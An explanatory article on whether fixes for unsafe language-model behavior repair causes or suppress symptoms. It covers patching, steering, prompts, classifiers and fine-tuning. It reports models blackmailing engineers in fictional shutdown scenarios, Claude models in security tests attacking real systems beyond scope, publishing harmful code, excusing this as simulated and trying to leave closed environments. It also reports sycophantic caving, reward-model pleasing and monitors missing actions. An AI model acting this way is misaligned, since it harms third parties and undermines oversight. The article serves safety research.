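# Repairing a Cause or Suppressing a Symptom: Choosing and Testing Fixes for Unsafe Behavior in Language Models

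## What it means to repair a cause or suppress a symptom

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Such models sometimes state falsehoods as facts, agree with users who are wrong, or help with requests they should decline. A developer who finds behavior like this can try to change the model's output or the process that produces it, which may lie inside the model or in its training. The two approaches can give the same results in a test but very different results afterwards.

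A model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, but choose B when the same question includes the user's comment "I think the answer is B," even though B is wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) call this caving in *Many Biases, One Circuit*. They measure how often a model switches to the hinted wrong option, among the questions it answers correctly without the hint. In the chat models they tested, the rate ranged from 4% to 98%, depending on the model and the form of the hint.

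A developer could stop the model from caving to a hinted answer by deleting any sentence that contains "I think the answer is" before the model reads it. Or the developer could find the part of the model that lets the hint affect the answer and reduce its influence. Either change can bring the measured rate of caving close to zero, but they fail in different cases because of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

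### How a model computes an answer, and how it learns to

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe the arithmetic: each layer adds something to the list and leaves the rest standing, so that

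new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output.

The attention output comes from many attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in those proportions. This is how a hint in the middle of a prompt can affect an answer at the end. The feed-forward part works on each token separately and, among other things, retrieves stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

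The list of numbers at a given layer is called an activation. In one common model with 7 billion parameters, it has 3,584 entries, so it is a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Researchers have found that some properties of a text, such as whether the model will refuse a request, vary along a line in this space, called a direction. They can measure such a property by how far an activation lies along the direction, and they can often change the model's behavior by adding or subtracting the direction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat representing properties as directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since other properties have more tangled representations. A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behavior.

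Each component's behavior depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training usually runs in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example conversations. In preference training, people or other models mark one of two answers as better, and developers make the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers and developers reward those that score well, for instance because a program confirms they are correct. Training procedures differ, but Tulu-3, a family of models with public snapshots from successive stages, went through all four.

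### Fixes, suppression and repair

Three kinds of unwanted behavior recur in the research on fixes. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as the tendency to shift a stated position toward what the user seems to want, or toward a show of authority, regardless of the evidence. Caving is the form of sycophancy that is easiest to measure. A refusal is a response that declines a request, and a jailbreak is a prompt designed to make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

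A developer chooses an output-level fix by looking only at the model's outputs or actions. Prompts, filters and training on examples of good behavior are all output-level fixes. A cause-level fix targets an identified internal process, or the training data or incentive that produced that process. Both terms describe how someone chose the fix, not whether it worked.

A fix results in suppression if the unwanted behavior stops appearing in tests but the process that produces it remains and can act again. It results in repair if the process has changed, the right behavior has replaced the unwanted behavior, and behavior that was already right has survived. Software engineers likewise consider a patch bad if it breaks other features. *FORGE* (2026) applies this standard to language models: a fix should correct the failing case, alter the weights as little as possible, preserve behavior on unaffected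 inputs, and keep every change traceable to the prompt that motivated it. A fix can meet that standard for one prompt and still leave a process that fails on the next, so repair as defined here also requires changing that process.

Test results alone cannot always distinguish suppression from repair. Barez and colleagues point out that two models may give the same answers but compute them in radically different ways, one using features that hold up in new situations and the other using a brittle shortcut.

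### Where a fix acts and whether the cause has changed

Each place where a developer can intervene, whether inside a model or outside it, has examples of fixes that reach the cause and fixes that do not. People often assume instead that a fix applied deep inside the model must reach the cause and that one applied from outside cannot.

| Where the fix acts | Signs that the cause changed | Cause still in place |
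|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples that explain why one action is better than another; behavior also improves in unfamiliar tests | Examples that closely resemble the test; behavior improves there and stays bad elsewhere |
| Weights | Fine-tuning on secure code, after insecure code had made a model harmful | An edit that hides a memorized passage until someone generates text by another method |
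| Activations | An edit to an internal value that the model's next steps then use | Steering that forces the answer with an unnaturally large push |
| Prompt | Removing the text that the model is copying | Telling the model not to copy it |
| Output | A new rule for picking tokens, where the old rule caused endless repetition | A filter that blocks a forbidden phrase |

The training-data row comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, some of which had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When Anthropic rewrote the responses to include deliberation about values, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, matched that result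 and did better on a broader assessment that looked little like the training data. All of these methods trained the model on outputs, and nobody identified the internal process involved, but the broad improvement suggests that the training changed a cause.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) describes fine-tuning that may have repaired a cause in one case and suppressed a symptom in another. The researchers started with a version of GPT-4o that gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after being trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the rate of harmful answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, a difference too small to tell the two treatments apart clearly. After further training, however, the model trained on secure code wrote insecure code less often than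 the one trained on health advice. The researchers suggest that the secure code reversed the original training more effectively, while the health advice mainly suppressed its wider effects. This evidence is suggestive at best, because practice in writing secure code would reduce insecure code whether or not it reversed the original training.

Direct edits to weights can mask a behavior too. In one example from *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), when an edited model always chose the most likely next token, it stopped immediately where it had previously recited a memorized passage. But a search that tracked five candidate continuations recovered the passage word for word. This single example doesn't show how often such masking occurs.

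Changes to activations last only while the model runs, but they can alter the state from which it computes its next step. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a model to track a state through a series of moves, then changed the internal value of the current state without changing the visible text. If the model used that value, it should apply the next move to the altered state. The model did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

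Shih and colleagues then examined a common form of steering, in which one adds a direction to a model's activations to make it perform a task such as translating English into Spanish. The steering worked, but the added directions were 26 times (in one model) and 77 times (in the other) as large as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without a proper demonstration of the task. Transplanting the natural activation itself at that layer had almost no effect. So the steered model reached the right answer without recreating the state in which it normally does the task. The result shows that correcting a model's answer does not prove that the process behind it has been corrected, although the tasks were harmless and the researchers chose these two settings because steering was strong there.

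Prompts and filters rarely repair the cause of unsafe behavior. Barez and colleagues observe that both leave the underlying model unchanged, and that anyone who downloads an openly released model can remove the filter. The exception is when the cause is in the prompt. Small models that operate software tools often repeat a command they have just seen fail. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) distinguishes two possible reasons. Either the model does not understand the error message, or it copies the failed command because the text is in its prompt. If the model is copying, rewording the error message does not help, and the fix is to remove the command's text from the prompt or block the model from generating it.

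### A worked example

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, A and B, and A is right. Without a hint, the model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0, so it picks A. A user's hint toward B adds 1.5 to B's score, so the model picks B. If the model instead draws its answer at random using the standard formula, in which each option's chance is proportional to *e* raised to its score, the hint lowers the chance of A from 73% to 38%.

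A filter that deletes sentences containing "I think the answer is" restores the original scores. But if the user writes "Pretty sure it's B," the sentence passes the filter, adds 1.5 to B's score and flips the answer. Setting the hint's weight to zero prevents this, because the hint then adds nothing however the user words it.

The model might also get a question wrong on its own, scoring B at +1.0 and the correct answer, A, at 0. If a user then suggests A, the hint raises A's score to 1.5 and the unmodified model switches to A. If the hint's weight is set to zero, the suggestion has no effect and the model still answers B.

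| The user's hint | No fix | Phrase filter | Hint weight zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: "I think the answer is B" | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer |
| Wrong: "Pretty sure it's B" | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Right answer |
| Right: "I think the answer is A" | Right answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer |
| Right: "Pretty sure it's A" | Right answer | Right answer | Wrong answer |

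Each column has two right answers out of four. A developer who tested only wrong hints would find that the zero weight gets both answers right and might call it a repair, but across all four cases it does no better than leaving the model alone.

No other fixed weight solves the problem in this example. A hint overrides the model's preference whenever its weight exceeds the model's lead. The lead is 1.0 in every row, so with any fixed weight the model follows both the good and bad hints or neither. If the lead were smaller when the model was wrong, say 0.4, a weight of 0.7 would make it follow the good hints and reject the bad ones. Otherwise the weight has to depend on the hint, for instance on whether the user gives a reason.

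Real models behave much like the toy. Gupta and colleagues reduced attention to the hint to a tenth of its normal level in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. This removed 75% of the caving added by a wrong hint, but also 76% of the accuracy added by a correct one. In a smaller run on a Llama model, the figures were 85% and 60%. One explanation, from *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), is that yielding to a mistaken user and learning from a correct one draw on partly overlapping components. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found that various methods against sycophancy often reduce yielding at the expense of learning from correct users. They conclude that the task is one of selectivity.

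### Judging a fix

The example suggests three questions to ask about any fix. The first is whether it generalizes, meaning that it works on inputs unlike those the developer used to make it. The phrase filter does not, because it fails as soon as the phrase is reworded. Training can have a similar weakness because it may leave old abilities in place. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning to cut a model's use of planted wrong hints to 5.9%, but the rate rose again to 11.1% after further training on unrelated reasoning problems.

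A fix can also cause capability loss, a drop in the model's useful performance. The zero weight does this when it discards good advice, and fine-tuning can do it too. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on examples of resisting users accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of users' valid corrections.

The last is how easily an outsider can audit what the fix does. Anyone can read a list of blocked phrases. The fix that generalizes better in the toy example is harder to check, because an auditor needs access to the model's activations to confirm that a hint has no influence inside it. Companies that offer a model only as a service often do not give that access.

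All three depend partly on what one takes the cause to be, because the same behavior has causes at several levels. The nearest cause of caving is a circuit, a small set of attention heads already present after pretraining. The training stages are another cause. Gupta and colleagues gave a pretrained model about 200 ordinary assistant examples containing no hints, and it began to cave in chat conversations. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. The incentives behind these stages are a third cause, since people who rate answers can prefer agreement, and training on their ratings can pass that preference on to the model. Disabling the heads makes a deep change to the circuit but doesn't change the incentive, so another round of training on the same ratings could bring caving back through a different mechanism. Better ratings would change the incentive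 but leave the heads in place for later training to activate.

A diagnosis at one level can be useful without a diagnosis at the others. In a longer account of the blackmail cases, Anthropic considered whether its behavioral training had accidentally rewarded the conduct, whether the conduct had spread from other parts of training, or whether gaps in safety training had let the model fall back on habits from pretraining. The company settled on the gaps, because nearly all of its safety data at the time was chat without tool use. That diagnosis was enough to guide the choice of new data, even though it did not identify a circuit. How deeply such a fix changes a model may also depend on earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behavior before the usual fine-tuning, and found that two models with identical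 fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen.

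## Finding the internal cause of an unwanted behavior

A developer has to find the process behind a behavior before changing it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish localizing, which identifies the components responsible for a behavior, from steering, which changes them, and note that researchers often fail to separate the two. The basic way to localize is to compare a run in which the model shows the unwanted behavior with a nearly identical run in which it doesn't, then copy parts of one run into the other.

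### The diagnosis step by step

The researcher first collects matched pairs of inputs. One input in each pair triggers the behavior and the other does not, and they should differ as little as possible in other ways. To study caving, one could pair a question that ends with "I think the answer is B" with the same question ending in "I think the question is hard." A question with no comment would be a poorer match, because a difference inside the model might then come from the presence of a comment rather than from the hint.

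The next step is to record the model's activations on both inputs and fit a probe, a small classifier trained to predict which kind of input produced an activation. If the probe fails at layer 8 and succeeds at layer 12, the layers in between are a good place to look. But the probe may depend on something that merely accompanies the hint, such as the letter B. Barez and colleagues urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

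Activation patching tests whether a component of the model causes the behavior. The researcher runs the model on a harmless input and saves each component's output. The researcher then runs the model on an input that triggers the behavior, but replaces one component's output with the saved one before the computation continues. If the model now answers correctly, the failure depended on that component's output. Patching in the other direction, from the triggering run into the harmless one, shows whether that component's output is enough to cause the failure.

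One remaining check is to patch randomly chosen components for comparison, using the same number from the same layers as the suspected ones, because any disturbance will change some answers. The other is to repeat the test on pairs with a different format, such as open questions instead of multiple choice, or a hint from a professor instead of the user.

### The recovery fraction

The usual summary of a patching experiment is the recovery fraction:

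recovery fraction = failures that the patch reverses ÷ all failures before the patch.

In a hypothetical experiment, a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly when the user adds a neutral comment. When the user gives a wrong hint instead, the model switches to the hinted answer on 200 of those 800. The researcher patches eight suspected attention heads and counts how many of these 200 failures return to the correct answer, then does the same with 20 random sets of eight heads. A second experiment uses a new format, in which the hint produces 160 failures.

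| Patch (invented numbers) | Original hint | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Eight suspected heads | 130 of 200 (65%) | 40 of 160 (25%) |
| Eight random heads, average | 18 of 200 (9%) | 13 of 160 (8%) |
| Entire final activation | 200 of 200 (100%) | 160 of 160 (100%) |

With the original hint, patching the suspected heads recovers 56 percentage points more than patching random heads. In the new format the advantage falls to 17 points, so most of the caving there must come from other parts of the model, and a fix aimed at these eight heads would probably not prevent it. Recovery in the bottom row is perfect simply because the final activation determines the answer, so replacing all of it reproduces the harmless run. A high recovery fraction is therefore informative only when the patch is small.

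The fraction also hides partial effects. In the earlier worked example, the right answer led by 1.0 until a hint worth 1.5 put the wrong answer ahead by 0.5. A patch that reduced the hint's effect by 0.4 would leave the wrong answer ahead by 0.1 and count as no recovery, while a reduction of 0.6 would put the right answer ahead by 0.1 and count as full recovery. Researchers therefore often report the change in scores as well.

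### Why a promising component may be the wrong one

A property can be easy to read from a model without affecting the behavior in question. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives a small, preliminary example. Researchers asked a model for the color of grass and examined its features, which are directions that a second network extracts by breaking activations into simpler parts. Two features were active on the same token of the prompt and favored green-related words in the output. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red," while suppressing the other had no effect.

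The feature that had looked inactive concerns the numerical codes that programmers use for colors. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue, so it does have a causal role, but in a different task. They could have guessed this from the later features it connects to, and they tested that idea on ten groups of similar-looking features. A language model had to pick out the feature in each group that would change the answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 from the standard descriptions and 0.355 when it also saw the connections. The descriptions alone were barely better than chance, and although the connections helped, the researchers would still need to suppress the features to confirm their effects.

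The same problem arises with more serious behavior. Several features in Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared to represent desperation, but only one, when strengthened, made the model resort to blackmail in a fictional shutdown scenario. A monitor built on one of the others could have tracked discussion of desperation and missed the feature that influenced the blackmail.

The place where a model stores or retrieves a fact may be a poor place to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a form of patching to find the layers that carried particular facts, then edited various layers to replace those facts. The patching results did not help identify the best layer to edit. Editing a layer could change a fact even when patching suggested that the model stored the fact elsewhere. An edit at one layer can outweigh what another contributes because every layer adds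 to the same running list of numbers.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) later found a more useful kind of localization, which separates the components that look up a fact from those that help turn it into an output. Edits confined to the lookup components held up better when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to retrain the model on the old fact. So knowing where something happens can guide a fix if the researcher has identified which step happens there.

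Backup components can cause the opposite error by making a real cause look irrelevant. Suppose either of two heads can carry a hint to the answer, but the second does so only when the first doesn't. The caving then stops only if researchers remove both heads. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2023) found a real case of backup heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of how the small model GPT-2 picks the right name to complete a sentence. When they disabled the heads that normally copy the name, other heads took over and performance barely fell. Researchers therefore need to patch groups of components before ruling any of them out. A fix that disables only the main component can also fail if further training strengthens the backup.

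### The Claude security incidents

These methods work best on short prompts with one clear right answer, and are harder to apply to a model that works alone for many hours. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real third-party systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target computer. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

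The incidents involved Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic studied the first three in depth. It considered the Mythos 5 case the most worrying because the model went to great lengths to publish harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside machines installed it from there. In July, the company described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote.

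The investigators read the reasoning and actions in each transcript. They also stopped saved transcripts at various points to ask the model what it was doing. In resampling experiments, they edited a transcript, let the model continue from there, and counted how often it still took the harmful action. This resembles activation patching, but the researcher replaces text instead of an internal value. They also used two interpretability tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the first, which describes an activation in words. The second measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word.

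Anthropic trusted the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them, but its own results give some reason to doubt that ranking. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers under normal questioning, and in 27% when investigators told it that the operators would not read the answer. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims, in its reasoning, that the environment was simulated, and about 50% when the investigators removed the reasoning.

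### Biased reasoning and recklessness

Anthropic named two problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The clearest evidence of bias came from showing Mythos 5 the same material in and out of context. When separate copies of the model saw each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly labeled only 1% that way in its reasoning. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the rest. The research model showed a smaller gap while it was testing whether the internet was real, 66% compared with 31%.

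If a mistaken belief had caused the harmful actions, correcting it should have stopped them. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the investigators added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share that went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from going ahead, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs. The model's stated belief was thus like the feature that did not affect the color of grass, in that the investigators could read it and even change it without changing the behavior. A milder reading is that the model stops only when it is certain the target is real.

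Other edits had a larger effect, and the ones that mattered differed between models. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Evidence that the company was genuine barely changed the share of runs that engaged with the target, which went from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read, without trying to change or break into anything. A direct note from the operator cut it to zero. The research model had lost its assigned target when the test environment shut down automatically. When the investigators gave it a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of that point.

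A model's own recent activity also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came last in the prompt, but in 40% when three of the model's own turns followed it. Anthropic suspects that momentum from the model's recent activity contributed to the biased reading of evidence, and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

The interpretability tools added little certainty. Mythos 5 referred to a simulation at 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool that describes internal activations produced text suggesting that the environment was real. In sentences about the simulation, words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered internally at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in similar text. Both results are consistent with unwritten doubts, but the description tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the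 evidence as weak. None of this work identified a circuit, so the strongest causal findings are about what in the prompt controlled the behavior.

An investigation of a separate incident supports part of the account. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the institute's test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies, so a flaw specific to Anthropic's training probably doesn't explain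 the whole pattern.

### A search of training that found no single cause

Anthropic then looked for the origin of biased reasoning in its training. It ran models going back to the Claude 4 series through 12 simulated scenarios, five times each, and scored them from 1 (best) to 10. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The improvement was uneven, since the earlier Mythos Preview had already reached 2.4.

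Next, the company searched records of reinforcement learning and found mild biased reasoning. For example, models argued that a forbidden shortcut was technically within the rules. If training had been rewarding this habit, it would probably have become more common. In Mythos 5, it fell from 3.4% of training episodes early on to 2.0% late in training, and it did not clearly rise in any model.

In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated, which matches the incidents more closely. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, and flaws in some of those tasks made the intended solution unavailable. The websites were in fact simulated, and Anthropic suggests that training mostly on simulated tasks may have biased its models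 toward assuming a simulation whenever they are uncertain. But this behavior also declined during training, and the company found no single root cause.

The search cannot fully rule out the training tasks as a cause. Some tasks can keep rewarding a behavior even as it declines overall, and counting episodes does not show what the model would have learned without those tasks. Finding that out would require retraining the model on different data.

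### What to do when no cause is found

Anthropic did run a training experiment of this kind, on a possible remedy. It built tasks made impossible by a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now thinks removing the tasks was a mistake.

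In the follow-up, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued its training with a broader set of these tasks. Its average biased-reasoning score fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model, trained from the same starting point, scored 4.1. Some of that difference may come from a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions in the released model's training. Because the follow-up changed the training itself, it is better evidence about what works than the search through old records, but it does not show that a lack of such tasks caused the bias.

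Lower scores for biased reasoning would matter little if the models still took harmful actions, so Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rates for older models were 21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 39% for Opus 4.8, so Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. The improvement was clearer on a test of whether models would try to leave a closed environment, where the rates were 56% for Opus 4.6 and 59% for Mythos 5, but 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

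The reason for the improvement is uncertain. In every harmful run of the exercise with no permitted solution, the model correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. The newer models drew this conclusion less often, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they did. XenoSpectrum's news report *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between Anthropic and the UK institute over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognize tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behavior in a simulation as important evidence of a failure even when the model writes that nothing is real.

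A developer in this position can reasonably adopt a remedy that works, but should not yet call it a repair. The resampling results also suggest precautions that do not require a full diagnosis, such as repeating the limits of a task during long runs and giving the model a way to stop when the task is impossible. Isolating the test environment would have prevented these incidents whatever their internal cause.

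A cause is easier to find when there is only one. In an earlier exercise, Anthropic trained a model with the hidden objective of pleasing the automated systems that score answers during training. Four teams who did not know this had to investigate the model and explain the root cause of one of its 52 resulting behaviors. The team with only ordinary outside access did not discover the objective, while the teams with the model's weights and training data did. Anthropic had planted this defect, so its origin was known, but the bias in Mythos 5 may have come from many parts of training at once.

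Anthropic's interpretability team has since shifted its focus from the long-term goal of fully understanding a network's mechanisms to finding the root causes of unwanted behavior and detecting misalignment that models do not put into words, as Lindsey describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team also does basic research on how models think and generalize. One reason for the shift is that written reasoning may become less useful as evidence, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey expects much of the new work to affect safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

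## Fixes made from outside: prompts, filters and training on behavior

A developer who has not found the cause of an unsafe behavior, as was the case for Anthropic with Mythos 5, can still choose a fix based on behavior alone. The options range from a sentence in the prompt, which takes a minute to add or remove, to further training that changes the model's weights. Some can change much more of the model than others, but none of them lets the developer choose which internal process changes.

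### System prompts

A system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message, such as "Do not provide instructions related to bomb making." It does not change the weights, but attention heads can carry its information into every activation that follows. Barez and colleagues report that prompting often works better than more invasive methods, especially in models that follow instructions well. Its influence can fade in long conversations, where the model tends to continue the pattern of earlier exchanges.

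*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) measured how much a system prompt changes a model's computation. The researchers gave 17 open models 100 questions, with and without each of 20 system prompts, and compared the activations at every layer. They counted a layer as altered if the two sets of activations scored below 0.95 on a standard similarity measure, where 1 means the patterns match. In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona, such as a Shakespearean actor, altered 50% of layers on average. Safety prompts altered 7%, statistically indistinguishable from the 5% for prompts with almost no content. Yet a probe could identify the type of prompt at every layer with at least 85% accuracy, so the safety instruction was present throughout the model but changed little of what it computed.

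Usama and Chang conclude that safety prompts act as a late filter, and that this helps explain why jailbreaks get past them. Their experiment does not establish this, because it used 100 harmless questions about facts, reasoning and writing, which gave the safety prompts little to filter. They also found that the prompt "You have no restrictions" altered the same layers as the safety prompts by almost the same amount, but this does not show that the prompts have the same effect, because two prompts can alter the same layers in opposite directions.

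A system prompt is the sensible choice when a developer needs a change the same day, cannot retrain the model, or mainly wants a different format or tone. It is also an easy way to test whether the model can already behave well when asked. However, it does not guarantee that the model will follow the instruction when a user argues against it.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

A filter can be a list of phrases, but developers often use a classifier, a separate model that scores how likely a text is to be harmful. An input classifier checks the request before the main model answers, and an output classifier checks the answer before the user sees it. The developer sets a threshold and blocks any text that scores at or above it. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) sets this threshold in two ways. One maximizes the sum of the share of harmful texts caught and the share of harmless texts let through.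 The other uses the lowest score of any known harmful text, which catches all of them but may block many more harmless texts.

False alarms are a bigger problem in use than in tests, because most real requests are harmless. The classifier in *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) caught 391 of 397 violations in its test and wrongly flagged one of 238 harmless texts. Almost every text it flagged was a real violation, partly because violations made up 63% of the test. If a service received a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would catch about 985 harmful requests and wrongly flag about 4,200 harmless ones.

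| Per million requests (illustrative) | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 985 | 4,200 |
| Let through | 15 | 994,800 |

Now only 19% of the blocked requests are harmful. The number of false alarms is also very uncertain, because the estimate is based on a single error in the test. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.01% to 2.3%, or roughly 100 to 23,000 blocked harmless requests.

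The share of harmful texts that a classifier catches depends on the kind of harm. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's content-safety classifier. The classifier flagged 85% of one collection of violations, with a false-alarm rate of 9%, but only 54% of prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a tool-using model reads), with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

A classifier changes nothing inside the main model. It makes sense when the harm is severe and recognizable from the text alone, and when every user has to go through the developer's service, which is why companies use classifiers against jailbreaks. It works less well against hallucination and caving, because a confident false answer can look just like a true one.

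### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning makes the good answers in a set of examples more likely. For each example, training reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ log p(next token of the good answer | prompt and answer so far).

A token that the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 0.9 adds 0.11. Training calculates how a small change to each trainable weight would affect the total loss, then adjusts those weights slightly to lower it. To save computation, developers often freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, called a low-rank adapter or LoRA.

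Training on behavior can change any process in the model, but the loss depends only on the probabilities of the words in the examples. If every example shows the model resisting a mistaken user, the model may learn to contradict users whether or not they are right, so the developer also needs examples in which the user is right.

The wording of the training examples can also make the new behavior fragile. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that training on formulaic refusals teaches a model to answer many different harmful requests with a few stock sentences barely related to the requests. The model learns this quickly, but later fine-tuning on harmless material easily overwrites it. Training on answers designed to avoid this problem made safe behavior more durable.

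Supervised fine-tuning is a sensible choice when people can write or check good answers and a prompt is not reliable enough. But the training loss does not include the bad answer, so the model may keep a strong tendency to give it.

### Preference training

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. As *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) explains, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and does so without the separate reward model that earlier methods needed. For one pair, the loss is

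loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

- x is the prompt, y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy from before training, so each ratio measures how far training has moved that answer.
- β sets how strongly the loss responds to these movements. With a small β, the model has to move further from the frozen copy before the loss levels off.
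- σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the term in square brackets becomes 1.386, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.626. The loss falls to the same value if the preferred answer becomes half as likely and the rejected one an eighth as likely. The lost probability then goes to other answers, which do not appear in the loss. *Unintentional Unalignment* shows that it can go to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one.

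Researchers disagree about how deeply DPO changes a model. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *D-STEER*, argue that it leaves the model's internal beliefs alone and nudges activations along a few directions. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives the approximation as

activation after DPO ≈ activation before DPO + a fixed direction × a constant.

For any two possible next tokens, the difference between their log-probabilities depends on how far the final activation lies along one particular direction, so pushing every activation that way is a simple way to favor one token over the other. Like the fixed hint weight in the earlier worked example, a constant push cannot separate good hints from bad ones.

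*The Value Axis* (2026) provides some evidence that preference training can change a model's internal signal of value as well as its behavior, at least for something as simple as a favorite word. The paper examines an internal direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track, and uses DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a particular word. After training, the direction ranked the preferred word highest more often in 44 of the models, with an average increase of 15.2 percentage points across all 50.

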